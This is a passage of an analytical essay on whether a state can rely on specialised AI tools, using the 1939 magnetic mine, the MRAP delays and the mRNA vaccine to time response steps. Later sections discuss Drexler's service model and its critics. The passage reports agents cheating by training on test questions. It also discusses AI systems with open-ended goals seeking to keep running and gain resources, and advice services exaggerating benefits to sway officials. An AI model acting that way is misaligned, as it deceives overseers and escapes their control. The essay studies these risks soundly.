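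This answer is partly right. A ministry with spoiling grain has limited time, so what a system could eventually learn matters little. But as with the no-free-lunch theorem, performance over all possible problems is a poor measure, because most of those problems never arise. A system could do very badly at nearly all of them and still learn every task a government needs. If SAI could do that, Hassabis would have good reason to call it general, even if it produced specialists.

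The case for specialisation also mostly concerns how good a finished system is, not how soon it is ready. AlphaFold shows that a specialist can be excellent, which helps after day *T*, but it doesn't show that specialising makes day *T* come sooner. Broad training may even speed up learning. In the household robot study described earlier, models first trained on all 100 tasks later did much better as specialists than models without that training. The proposal partly allows for this by recommending that systems first learn general knowledge from large amounts of unlabelled data.

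Measuring speed of learning also requires a target. In the example with the 90-day problem, the agent reaches 60% of full value in 2 days and the tool reaches 100% in 30. The agent is faster if 60% is enough; otherwise the tool is. The proposal limits SAI to tasks with "utility", but leaves open what utility is and who decides. The ministry decides which task is worth learning while it notices and specifies the problem, which takes 15 days in the grain example. A system that could learn any task instantly would save the 60 days of building but could not start until those 15 days were over.

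## How quickly states have answered surprises

The 120 days in the grain example are invented, but governments have left dated records of how they answered real surprises. Most of the answers were manufactured products, and none was an AI tool. They still went through the same steps, from noticing the problem to putting the answer to use, so the dates can show which steps were slow.

### One mine on the mudflats

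Britain declared war on Germany on 3 September 1939. Within a week, the Admiralty suspected from the way ships were sinking off the east coast that Germany was using *magnetic mines*, which lie on the seabed and explode when a steel ship passing overhead changes the magnetic field. British minesweepers could only clear moored mines that explode on contact. Stephen Roskill's official history of the naval war (in the first of two chapters called *The Sea Approaches and Coastal Waters*) dates the confirmation to 16 September, when an underwater explosion damaged a merchant ship without breaking through its hull. *Minesweeping in the Second World War* (Stanley, 2020) dates it to early October, after two ships sank in waters that the navy had already swept.

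Britain had laid magnetic mines in 1918, and a 1919 report urged the navy to keep looking for ways to destroy them. In July 1939 the navy tested a magnetic sweep, which worked reasonably well against British mines. But a sweep has to imitate a ship closely enough to set the mine off, so its designers needed to know the German mine's *firing rule*, the exact magnetic change that triggers it. The navy lacked this one essential fact, but by the grades of novelty used earlier, the German mine was at most a new combination.

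The navy did not learn that fact for another 68 days. By the end of October, mines of all kinds had sunk 19 merchant ships, and they sank 27 more in November. At one point only one of the three deep channels into the Port of London was open. On 23 November, the navy recovered a mine that an aircraft had dropped on the mudflats at Shoeburyness, at the mouth of the Thames. Lieutenant-Commander J. G. D. Ouvry took it apart at great risk. The mine responded to a change in the vertical part of the magnetic field, whereas the British mine responded to how fast the horizontal part was changing.

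By early January 1940 the navy was testing three ways to explode magnetic mines safely. One was a ship with a 450-ton electromagnet in its bows. It set off a mine 40 yards from its hull and soon needed repairs. Another was a bomber carrying a magnetic coil 48 feet across, which flew too fast to follow a precise path. The most successful was the *LL sweep*, in which two vessels steamed side by side, towing floating electric cables. Pulses of current through the cables created a magnetic field over at least ten acres of seabed.

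In March the navy decided to fit the LL sweep to every minesweeper that could carry it. According to Roskill's second chapter, the first four trawlers started work on 28 March and quickly exploded four mines. The explosions damaged the trawlers so badly that the navy had to strengthen the seventy that shipyards were then fitting out. Nearly seventy were in service by late June.

It took 207 days from the start of the war to get the first four trawlers working, and about three more months to equip a fleet.

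### Vehicles that already existed

In the American case, by contrast, the design was ready years before anyone ordered it in quantity. In Iraq, insurgents attacked American vehicles with mines and home-made bombs. A *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected* vehicle, or MRAP, has a V-shaped armoured hull that deflects a blast from below. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008) reports that a marine was four to five times less likely to be killed or injured in an MRAP than in an armoured Humvee, which has a flat underside.

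Rhodesia developed mine-resistant vehicles during its civil war, and South Africa began doing so in the early 1970s. American reports on the Gulf War and the intervention in Somalia recommended similar protection. In April 2002, a study for the US Army compared seven foreign models. The Department of Defense therefore knew about the threat and the remedy before the insurgency in Iraq began in 2003.

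In November 2004 the command that buys equipment for the Marine Corps received a draft request for mine-resistant vehicles (MRAPs). It asked industry what was available and by December had found nine possible suppliers. On 17 February 2005 commanders in Iraq formally requested 1,169 MRAPs as an urgent need. But in June the Commandant, who heads the Marine Corps, decided to replace every Humvee in Iraq with an armoured version that was already in production. The staff handling the MRAP request took his decision as the answer to it and stopped work in August. They never sent the request to the council that could have approved it, and an information technology specialist closed the file on 7 November 2006. The Commandant later told auditors that he had not meant to rule out MRAPs.

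By then, commanders in Iraq had made a new request through a process shared by all the armed services. They asked for 185 vehicles in May 2006 and 1,000 more in July. The department awarded the first contracts in November, 21 months after the original request. It made MRAPs its top purchasing priority in May 2007 and had shipped 12,073 by November 2008.

On these dates, the decision took 21 months and production and shipping took 24. Production and shipping took that long mainly because the order grew to more than 15,000 vehicles. At the average rate of about 500 a month, the original 1,169 would have taken less than three months, although factories would have been slower at first. A smaller purchase better shows what was possible. In April 2005 a task force released money for 122 vehicles of the same type, and the first arrived in August.

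The Marine Corps has a reasonable defence. The armoured Humvees were the quickest improvement available, most attacks at the time came from the side, and military officials said no company could have supplied so many MRAPs quickly. The general who signed the request told the auditors that he had expected the vehicles within two to five years. But the auditors pointed out that the request gave the vehicles the highest priority and called the need urgent.

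The general also said he made the request because he expected the insurgents to find a way to counter the armoured Humvee. They did, and attacks from below increased in the summer of 2006. The Marine Corps therefore had a correct forecast and a list of suppliers more than a year earlier, so a better forecasting tool would have added little.

### Designing a vaccine in two days

Chinese authorities shared the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Scientists at the company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a sequence for their mRNA vaccine by 13 January, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. mRNA vaccines contain genetic instructions for making one of a virus's proteins, so that the body produces the protein and learns to attack it. *mRNA vaccines for COVID-19* reports that Moderna delivered the vaccine 42 days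 after the sequence of the virus's spike protein came out. The first volunteer received it on 16 March.

Testing took most of the rest of the year. *Potential of Immune-Related Therapy in COVID-19* describes a first trial with 120 volunteers, a second with 600 that began on 29 May, and a planned third with 30,000 at 89 sites. Volunteers in the third would each receive two injections of either the vaccine or a placebo, 28 days apart. American regulators authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 18 December, 342 days after the Chinese authorities shared the genome and 277 days after the first injection.

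A trial like this can't produce a result until enough people fall ill. Enrolling more volunteers can shorten the wait, but using a faster computer can't. If 15,000 volunteers receive the placebo and one in 200 of them catches the disease each month, there are 75 cases a month to compare with the number in the vaccinated group. If only 1,500 people received the placebo, there would be seven or eight cases a month, and it would take ten times as long to collect the same evidence.

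The two days of design depended on years of earlier research. *The evolution and future of influenza pandemic preparedness* explains that mRNA vaccine production can begin as soon as the target's genetic sequence is known, and does not require the chicken eggs in which manufacturers grow many influenza vaccines. Researchers had already tested mRNA vaccines against influenza in mice, ferrets and pigs. Others had learned from the related coronavirus that causes MERS how to keep the spike protein in a shape that produces useful antibodies. If the new virus had come from a family nobody had studied, choosing the right protein and shape might have taken far longer.

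### Where faster design would have helped

The table sets out the three cases, with approval included under specifying.

| Step | Magnetic mine | MRAP | mRNA vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 13 days, to 16 September 1939 | Threat known before 2003 | Before 11 January 2020 |
| Specifying | 68 days, to 23 November | 21 months from formal request to contracts, November 2006 | 2 days, to 13 January |
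| Building | About 6 weeks, to early January 1940 | 24 months for 12,073 vehicles, including testing and shipping | 9 weeks to the first injection, 16 March |
| Testing | About 12 weeks, including fitting out the first trawlers | Included above | 9 months, to 18 December |
| Putting into use | First 4 trawlers on 28 March, nearly 70 by late June | Included above | From December 2020 |
| Slowest step | Testing and fitting out | Approval, for the original order | Testing |

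If an AI system had produced each design instantly, it would have saved at most six weeks on the magnetic mine, and probably much less, because people still had to make the cables and equip the tugs. It would have saved no time on the MRAP and at most two days on the vaccine.

AI could have helped in other ways. The navy might have learned from a simulation of an explosion near a trawler that it needed to strengthen the hulls before the first four went to sea. It might also have learned something about the firing rule by comparing the ships the mines sank with those they didn't, although it had few cases and many of the mines were ordinary ones. In the Marine Corps, software that tracked urgent requests could have flagged one that nobody had worked on for months. But somebody with authority would still have had to act on the warning.

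A general agent would have faced most of the same delays, because it too would have needed a German mine to examine, a signed contract and thousands of volunteers. When one of these is the slowest step, a state with only specialised tools loses little by not having an agent. This weakens the fourth premise, because even when the missing tool arrives late, an agent may not be able to do much better in the meantime.

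The cases are a less reliable guide to problems that software can solve. A finished AI tool can be copied in seconds, whereas each trawler needed its own cables and the marines needed enough vehicles to carry them. Developing the first working version is therefore likely to take a larger share of the total time for an AI tool, so faster design would save more. The delay in approving the MRAP could easily happen with software too, since it had little to do with manufacturing.

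All three problems were also fairly familiar. The navy knew about magnetic mines, the Pentagon knew about mines under vehicles, and vaccine designers knew about coronaviruses. Officials might need months to work out what to ask for when a problem is of an unlisted kind, but none of these clearly was.

### When the opponent answers back

Britain had to counter the magnetic mine more than once. In the spring of 1940 the Germans reversed the polarity of some mines, so minesweepers had to sweep the same water twice. In August the navy discovered mines that ignored the first few ships to pass over them. *Acoustic mines*, which respond to the sound of a ship, appeared in October. The navy recovered one late that month and developed a sweep that used a vibrating hammer to make a noise like a ship's. Stanley reports that the navy was fitting the hammer widely before the end of the year.

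That was less than three months after the acoustic mine first appeared, compared with nearly seven months for the first answer to the magnetic mine. The navy now had scientists, sweepers and crews working on the problem, which probably helped. But it again needed a captured mine before it could design an effective sweep.

A simple calculation shows why speed matters more in such a contest. If the enemy changes its weapon every *M* days and the state needs *T* days to answer each change, the state has no answer for a fraction *T*/*M* of the time, provided *T* is less than *M*. With a change every 90 days, an answer that takes 60 days leaves the state exposed two thirds of the time, and one that takes 10 days, a ninth of the time. If the enemy changes its weapon every 30 days and each answer takes 60, every answer arrives after the enemy has changed its weapon again. If AI halves both *M* and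 *T*, the fraction *T*/*M* stays the same.

The war in Ukraine has a similar contest between drones and jamming. When defenders jam a drone's radio link, operators switch to other frequencies, and defenders then have to adjust their jammers. Since 2024 both sides have also used drones steered through a long optical fibre, like the cable-steered one discussed earlier. The fibre adds weight and can snag or break, but it has forced defenders to rely more on physical protection, such as nets over roads. Some drones instead carry software that keeps them on target if they lose the radio link near the end of a flight.

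This contest has no single starting date or final answer, so it doesn't fit in the table. Operators notice quickly when their drones stop responding, can test a new version at the front the same week, and can often install new software on drones they already have. Design is therefore likely to account for more of the delay than it did with the vaccine or the MRAP, and a state with a fast tool-builder could gain a real advantage. Faster design would not remove the need for fibre to make new fibre drones or for people to put up nets.

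### Preparing before the surprise

States can do some of the slow work before they know what the problem will be. The mRNA vaccine is an example of a *general-purpose platform*, a method that developers can adapt to a new target without starting again. Researchers can go further by developing and testing a *prototype vaccine* against one member of a virus family. If a dangerous relative appears, they change the target and reuse much of what they learned about doses, safety and manufacturing. This helps only if the new virus belongs to a family they chose to study.

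Britain's experience with mines suggests that such broad preparation can be a better investment than a tool for one expected threat. In 1939 officials cut the navy's funding for a ship to destroy magnetic mines, calling it "unwarranted expenditure". Building the ship might not have achieved much, because ships of this type later proved unsuccessful. The navy's pre-war research into the magnetism of ships, however, was useful regardless of the German firing rule. According to The Engineer's *November 1945*, it laid the groundwork for *degaussing*, which uses electric cables to reduce a ship's magnetism, making it less likely to set off a mine.

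Even so, the navy had to create an organisation for degaussing from nothing. The work needed huge amounts of cable and space in shipyards that were already overloaded, and Roskill compares it to arming the whole merchant fleet. By contrast, the Admiralty had planned convoys before the war, and the first regular ones along the east coast started on 6 September 1939, three days after Britain declared war.

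States can also collect some of the data they will need in advance. A health ministry can keep records of known viruses, and a navy can measure the magnetic fields of its own ships. These records shorten the work once the problem is clear. But the one fact Britain lacked in 1939 was how Germany's magnetic mines were triggered, and it could learn that only by examining a mine.

States can also prepare by agreeing on approvals and money beforehand. In 2020 the US government set up Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to deliver 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine by January 2021. The vaccines still had to go through trials, but the government paid for manufacturing while the trials were under way, so doses were ready when a vaccine succeeded. If a vaccine had failed, the government would have lost the money.

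### Offices for buying things quickly

Some states have permanent offices for urgent purchases. In September 2004 the US Department of Defense established the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell to help meet needs that, if unmet within 120 days, could cost lives or cause a mission to fail. In July 2005 the Joint Chiefs of Staff added a procedure for approving and paying for such requests. The procedure was meant to speed up the delivery of available systems, so it could have helped marines get MRAPs but would have been less useful to someone who needed something not yet invented.

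The MRAP request did not go through this fast procedure in 2005, although the procedure was already available. Marine Corps staff knew about it, and the Department of Defense Inspector General found that they could and should have suggested it to the commanders that July.

The Marine Corps also had its own process for urgent requests. POGO's *Government Audit* reports that the Naval Audit Service examined it in 2007 and concluded that it "was not effective". The auditors looked at 29 of the 113 urgent requests that marines submitted between January 2005 and August 2006, and could not measure how effective the process was.

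The MRAP programme moved much faster once senior leaders backed it. *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008), by Congress's audit office, GAO, counted about 6,600 vehicles in use by July 2008. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) attributes the speed to a buying approach that the Defense Department tailored to the programme, and reports that about $22.7 billion was set aside for more than 16,000 vehicles. Few urgent requests are likely to get that much money or the personal attention of the Secretary of Defense, so the programme is weak evidence that the ordinary process for urgent requests would work for a smaller problem.

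GAO also concluded more broadly that the government should invest earlier in science and technology if it wants later purchasing to go well. To address slow decisions, Congress used its defence act for 2009 to order an independent study of the processes for urgent requests, including ways to get each request to the right authority within 60 days.

These audits cover one country's armed forces in the 2000s, and the Marine Corps had revised its procedures by the end of 2008. They are still useful to a ministry that plans to order AI tools in an emergency. A tool-builder that needs two days helps little if each request takes 60 days to reach someone who can approve it. The ministry could remove most of that delay by letting the officials who find the fungus start the builder themselves, within a budget agreed beforehand. It would have to accept that some tools would turn out to be unnecessary.

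### Surprises that left no time

Adaptation is easier to study in states that survived long enough to adapt. Germany had only about 1,500 magnetic mines when the war began and laid 470 of them in the first three months. Roskill thinks Britain's difficulties "might well have become critical" if Germany had had more. The same 207-day response could then have been too slow to keep the Port of London open, and historians might now study the port's closure instead of the success of the LL sweep.

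France had much less time in 1940. It signed an armistice on 22 June, 43 days after Germany attacked. French officers could learn from the first defeats, but they could not design new equipment, manufacture it and train an army to use it in that time. A list of only successful adaptations would omit this case.

Suppose ten states each face a surprise and each needs 200 days to build an answer. Four of the contests end within 100 days, and the other six last for years. The answer comes too late in four cases out of ten, but someone who studied only the states that produced an answer would find six, all in time, and might conclude that 200 days is usually fast enough.

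The bias can also be towards slow cases. The Inspector General investigated the MRAP request because of allegations that delay had led to marines' deaths. An urgent purchase that arrived on time would be less likely to be audited, so the best-documented military purchases may be unusually slow.

Neither bias affects the order of events within a single case, so the evidence about slow steps is more reliable than any estimate of how often states respond in time. A surprise that decides a contest in six weeks leaves little time for any of these steps. The state would have to rely on what it already had, and on how well its people or an agent could find new uses for it.

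## Whether a system that builds any tool is itself general

A fast tool-builder doesn't help much with surprises unless it can build many kinds of tool. Suppose a state's tools cover 95 of every 100 serious problems, and its builder can produce a tool for three of the other five. The remaining two are probably the least familiar. To cover them, the state needs a builder that can make tools for problems unlike any it has worked on. Such a builder looks a lot like the general AI the state chose to do without.

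This creates a dilemma for anyone who argues that a state with only specialised tools can commission new ones as problems arise. If the builder is narrow, there will be some unforeseen problems it can't build tools for. A builder broad enough to cover them all would itself be general, and the state might as well have put it to work on the problems directly.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed Drexler's report with him before it came out, raised a similar objection to Drexler's model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in *Comments on CAIS* (Ngo, 2019). Ngo argues that it is harder to make sure that more powerful services are safe, but harder to combine weaker ones into something that can compete with a unified agent.

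### Breadth, learning and goals

A system that builds tools could be "general" in three ways. It could already be able to do many kinds of work. It could be able to learn skills it lacks. Or it could choose its own tasks to serve a goal that continues beyond any single order.

A system can have some of these properties without the others. Drexler points out that an expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve hard problems brilliantly, so competence doesn't require continued learning. Some image-recognition systems can learn a new category from one example, but they only work with pictures. A trading program may choose its own trades for years without doing anything else.

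The case for building only tools is mostly about control, so the main worry is a system with its own goals. A builder that can make tools for unforeseen problems needs considerable breadth or ability to learn, but the dilemma gives no reason to think it also needs its own goals.

The builder may also need less breadth than the dilemma suggests. A programmer can write a chess program that beats her. Drexler similarly argues that developing an AI capability means building a system that has it, and that the system doing the building need not change. A builder could therefore produce a good fungus tool without knowing much about fungi, if somebody gave it the right data. If nobody knows which data are right, the builder has to work that out, which requires much more breadth.

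### Dividing up the work of building

Drexler answers the dilemma by arguing that the builder need not be a single system. He writes that the general capacity to develop new services is "not itself a thing or an agent". AI development already consists of loosely connected jobs, such as improving training methods, writing benchmarks, searching for better network architectures and designing chips. None of these jobs requires a system that can do everything.

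He sketches a system for engineering design that shows how the work could be divided. A ministry might use something like it to build its fungus tool:

1. One service talks with officials and turns their request into an informal description of the tool.
2. Another turns the description into a technical specification, and helps officials to refine their aims and limits.
3. A third proposes designs, simulates them, scores them against the specification and tries again.
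4. A shared library stores useful designs, so that later projects can build on them.
5. Further services screen the result and compare it with competing designs before anyone puts it to use.

Each service does a bounded job and doesn't need any aims for next year's harvest. Drexler argues that optimising a system heavily for such a job makes wider aims less likely, because any effort that goes to something else lowers its score. The finished tool can also be software that no longer learns, so officials use exactly what the testers examined.

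People can be involved in three ways. They can participate by doing some of the development work themselves, which may slow it down. They can guide it by setting objectives and judging results. They can monitor it, for example by watching what information and resources the services use, and step in if something looks dangerous. Drexler thinks basic research on algorithms and training methods can run very fast with only guidance and monitoring, because it doesn't need to affect the outside world directly.

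A fungus tool affects the outside world, and for applications that do, he expects developers to need a lot of human involvement. He considers this part of making something useful rather than a burden, which is reasonable when officials are still working out what they want. But it also means that work on a ministry's order may not go as fast as he expects basic research to go.

Even if every service is bounded, the combination might behave like an agent. Rohin Shah, summarising Drexler's report, explains that it need not, because a group can behave quite differently from its members. Game theory, for example, is largely about groups of rational agents that produce strange results together. The services therefore need not share a goal, although they still could. Drexler accepts that some combinations could behave in unexpected ways, and writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services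 and unsafe agents.

### One broad system instead of many services

Ngo doubts that complex work can be divided so neatly among separate services. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He doesn't see how a service that understood the ideas could share all this with a separate service that wrote the comments.

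He accepts AI systems with many parts but objects to requiring people to specify the parts, or even to understand them, because he thinks systems that learn their own internal structure will do better. But he adds that if the parts don't need known tasks, each lobe of the human brain could count as a service. This is a serious difficulty for unlisted kinds of problem, because officials may not yet know enough to divide up the work.

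Shah expects separate services to arrive first, but thinks a single system would outperform them at most tasks once developers could build one. His reason is that *end-to-end training*, in which one system learns a whole task directly, has beaten more structured methods in vision and language.

Drexler replies that end-to-end training is powerful but suits bounded tasks. It is hard to specify a single objective that would train a system to hold a conversation, drive a car and do AI research. Such training can also miss useful examples, since data gathered only on roads would include few children chasing balls, a common sight in playgrounds. He would therefore train a model of human behaviour separately and use it in many systems.

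That reply is outdated in one respect. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post written more than four years after Drexler's report, argues that he neglected *foundation models*, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. According to the post, the report gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, though Drexler may not have meant this. A comment on the post goes further, saying that AI is moving towards one huge system that acts as a unified entity.

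Recent tool-builders fit the critics' prediction better than Drexler's picture of separate services. The agents that trained small models in ten hours and those that translated Bun all ran on general-purpose models. Sumner divided the Bun work among many agents, but they were copies of one model.

But all these agents were working on a job that a person had given them, so although the cases show broad abilities, they don't show that a good builder needs lasting goals. Some of the agents also cheated by training on test questions, so giving a system a bounded job does not guarantee good behaviour.

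A broad system might also make the separate services unnecessary. In a comment on Shah's summary, Wei Dai considers a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. Such a service would have few past cases to learn from, and a narrow system could easily miss what is new about the next one. A general reasoner might do better, but Dai points out that it could also replace many of the narrow services. A ministry with such a builder might skip the fungus tool and ask the builder what to do about the grain.

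### How a builder could become an agent

Dai also asks why nobody would connect the services to make an agent, or use them to design one, as soon as this became possible. Drexler argues in his report that people would have little reason to build an agent, because the services could already provide whatever an agent would. But he concedes that the services would make agents easier to build, and expects somebody to build one unless others actively prevent it. In a follow-up, *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, he writes that dangerous agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably".

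It could also happen gradually. Ngo imagines a chief executive who can't improve on the strategic advice of one AI system or on how another carries it out. The company then has no reason to keep her, so it merges the systems into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

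A similar risk comes from whatever chooses and combines the services. Ngo thinks this overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to manage long-term plans. If it acquired goals of its own, it would already have powerful services to pursue them with. He guesses that Drexler would also divide the overseer into bounded services. They would then disagree mainly about whether the divided overseer could compete with a unified one, and none of the experiments described earlier settles that.

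### Three builders a ministry might own

How much this matters to a state depends on what kind of builder it has. Consider three:

- A *tuner* adjusts existing models using data that people supply.
- A *specification builder* accepts any written description of a tool and works out how to make it.
- A *self-starting builder* looks for gaps in the state's tools and fills them without being asked.

The table shows how far each would give the state the three abilities that the original argument attributes to a general agent. The last column applies a rule that allows only tools, which do one limited kind of task and only when asked.

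| Builder | Handling unplanned problems | Combining fields | Finding strategies nobody asked for | Allowed by the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuner | Once people have gathered data | Mostly if people supply data from both fields | No | Yes |
| Specification builder | Once someone can describe the tool | Yes, within an order | Only if someone orders a tool for this | Unclear |
| Self-starting builder | Yes, if it notices them | Yes | Yes | No |

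The tuner is useful because people can give it very different data, such as photographs of spoiled grain one week and recordings of drones the next. In the fungus example, it might save most of the 60 days of building, but people would still have to do the earlier steps. If nobody thought to include records from vineyards, the tuner wouldn't search for them.

If the ministry ordered a tool to predict which stores will spoil and recommend how to treat them, the specification builder would have to work out what data it needed, which could lead it to research on grapes. But it would still be answering the ministry's question, so it would have no reason to suggest importing grain, even if that would be better for the country. Officials could get around this by ordering a tool that proposes ways to feed the country.

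A state that can order any specialised tool from an AI system could also order a general agent from it. Drexler acknowledges that comprehensive AI services would include building dangerous agents. A rule that allows only specialised tools therefore has to limit what the tool-building system may produce, as well as what that system itself may be.

It is unclear whether the rule allows the specification builder. The builder waits for orders, and each order is bounded, but "build whatever the specification describes" is hardly one kind of task. If it did count as one, almost any general system could qualify, because people can rephrase most tasks as orders to build something that does them. If it didn't count, the state could divide the builder into services, as Drexler suggests, and each service might pass on its own. Inspectors examining one system at a time would then approve all the parts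 of a builder they would have banned as a whole.

A more workable rule might ignore breadth and instead require a person to start every order, set its budget and end date, and approve the finished tool before anyone uses it. The specification builder could meet these conditions. But a state that adopted this rule would be giving up AI with lasting goals of its own, rather than general AI. That is harder to check, because inspectors can test a system's range of skills more easily than its aims.

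The self-starting builder fails even this looser rule. To find gaps without being asked, it needs a standing aim, such as keeping coverage above 95%, and filling a single order doesn't complete that aim. Drexler explains that goals of indefinite scope and duration can give a system reasons to keep itself running and to acquire resources, whereas translating a sentence does not. A builder that had to maintain coverage forever could always benefit from more computing power and access to government files.

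A ministry could get part of the benefit by separating the job of noticing problems from the job of building tools. A monitoring tool could report that some stores are spoiling in a way that no existing tool explains, an official could decide whether to act, and a specification builder could then build a tool to address it. The monitoring tool would miss trouble that didn't show up in its data, and the official's decision would take time.

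If another service recommended what to build or do, how its developers scored it would matter too. Drexler distinguishes advice optimised to produce results from advice optimised to produce results *if the client follows it*. Suppose treatment A would save 80 stores but has only a 50% chance of being accepted by officials, while treatment B would save 60 and has a 90% chance. A service scored on actual results should recommend B, because recommending B would save 54 stores on average and recommending A would save 40. It could also raise its score by exaggerating the benefits to make officials more likely to agree. A service scored on what would happen if officials followed its advice should recommend A, and it would gain nothing by persuading them.

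Drexler warns that competition may still favour systems whose advice is appealing rather than good. Officials might also get used to good advice and start approving every proposal without reading it. The ministry would then, without anyone having decided on it, have something very close to a system that builds tools on its own initiative.
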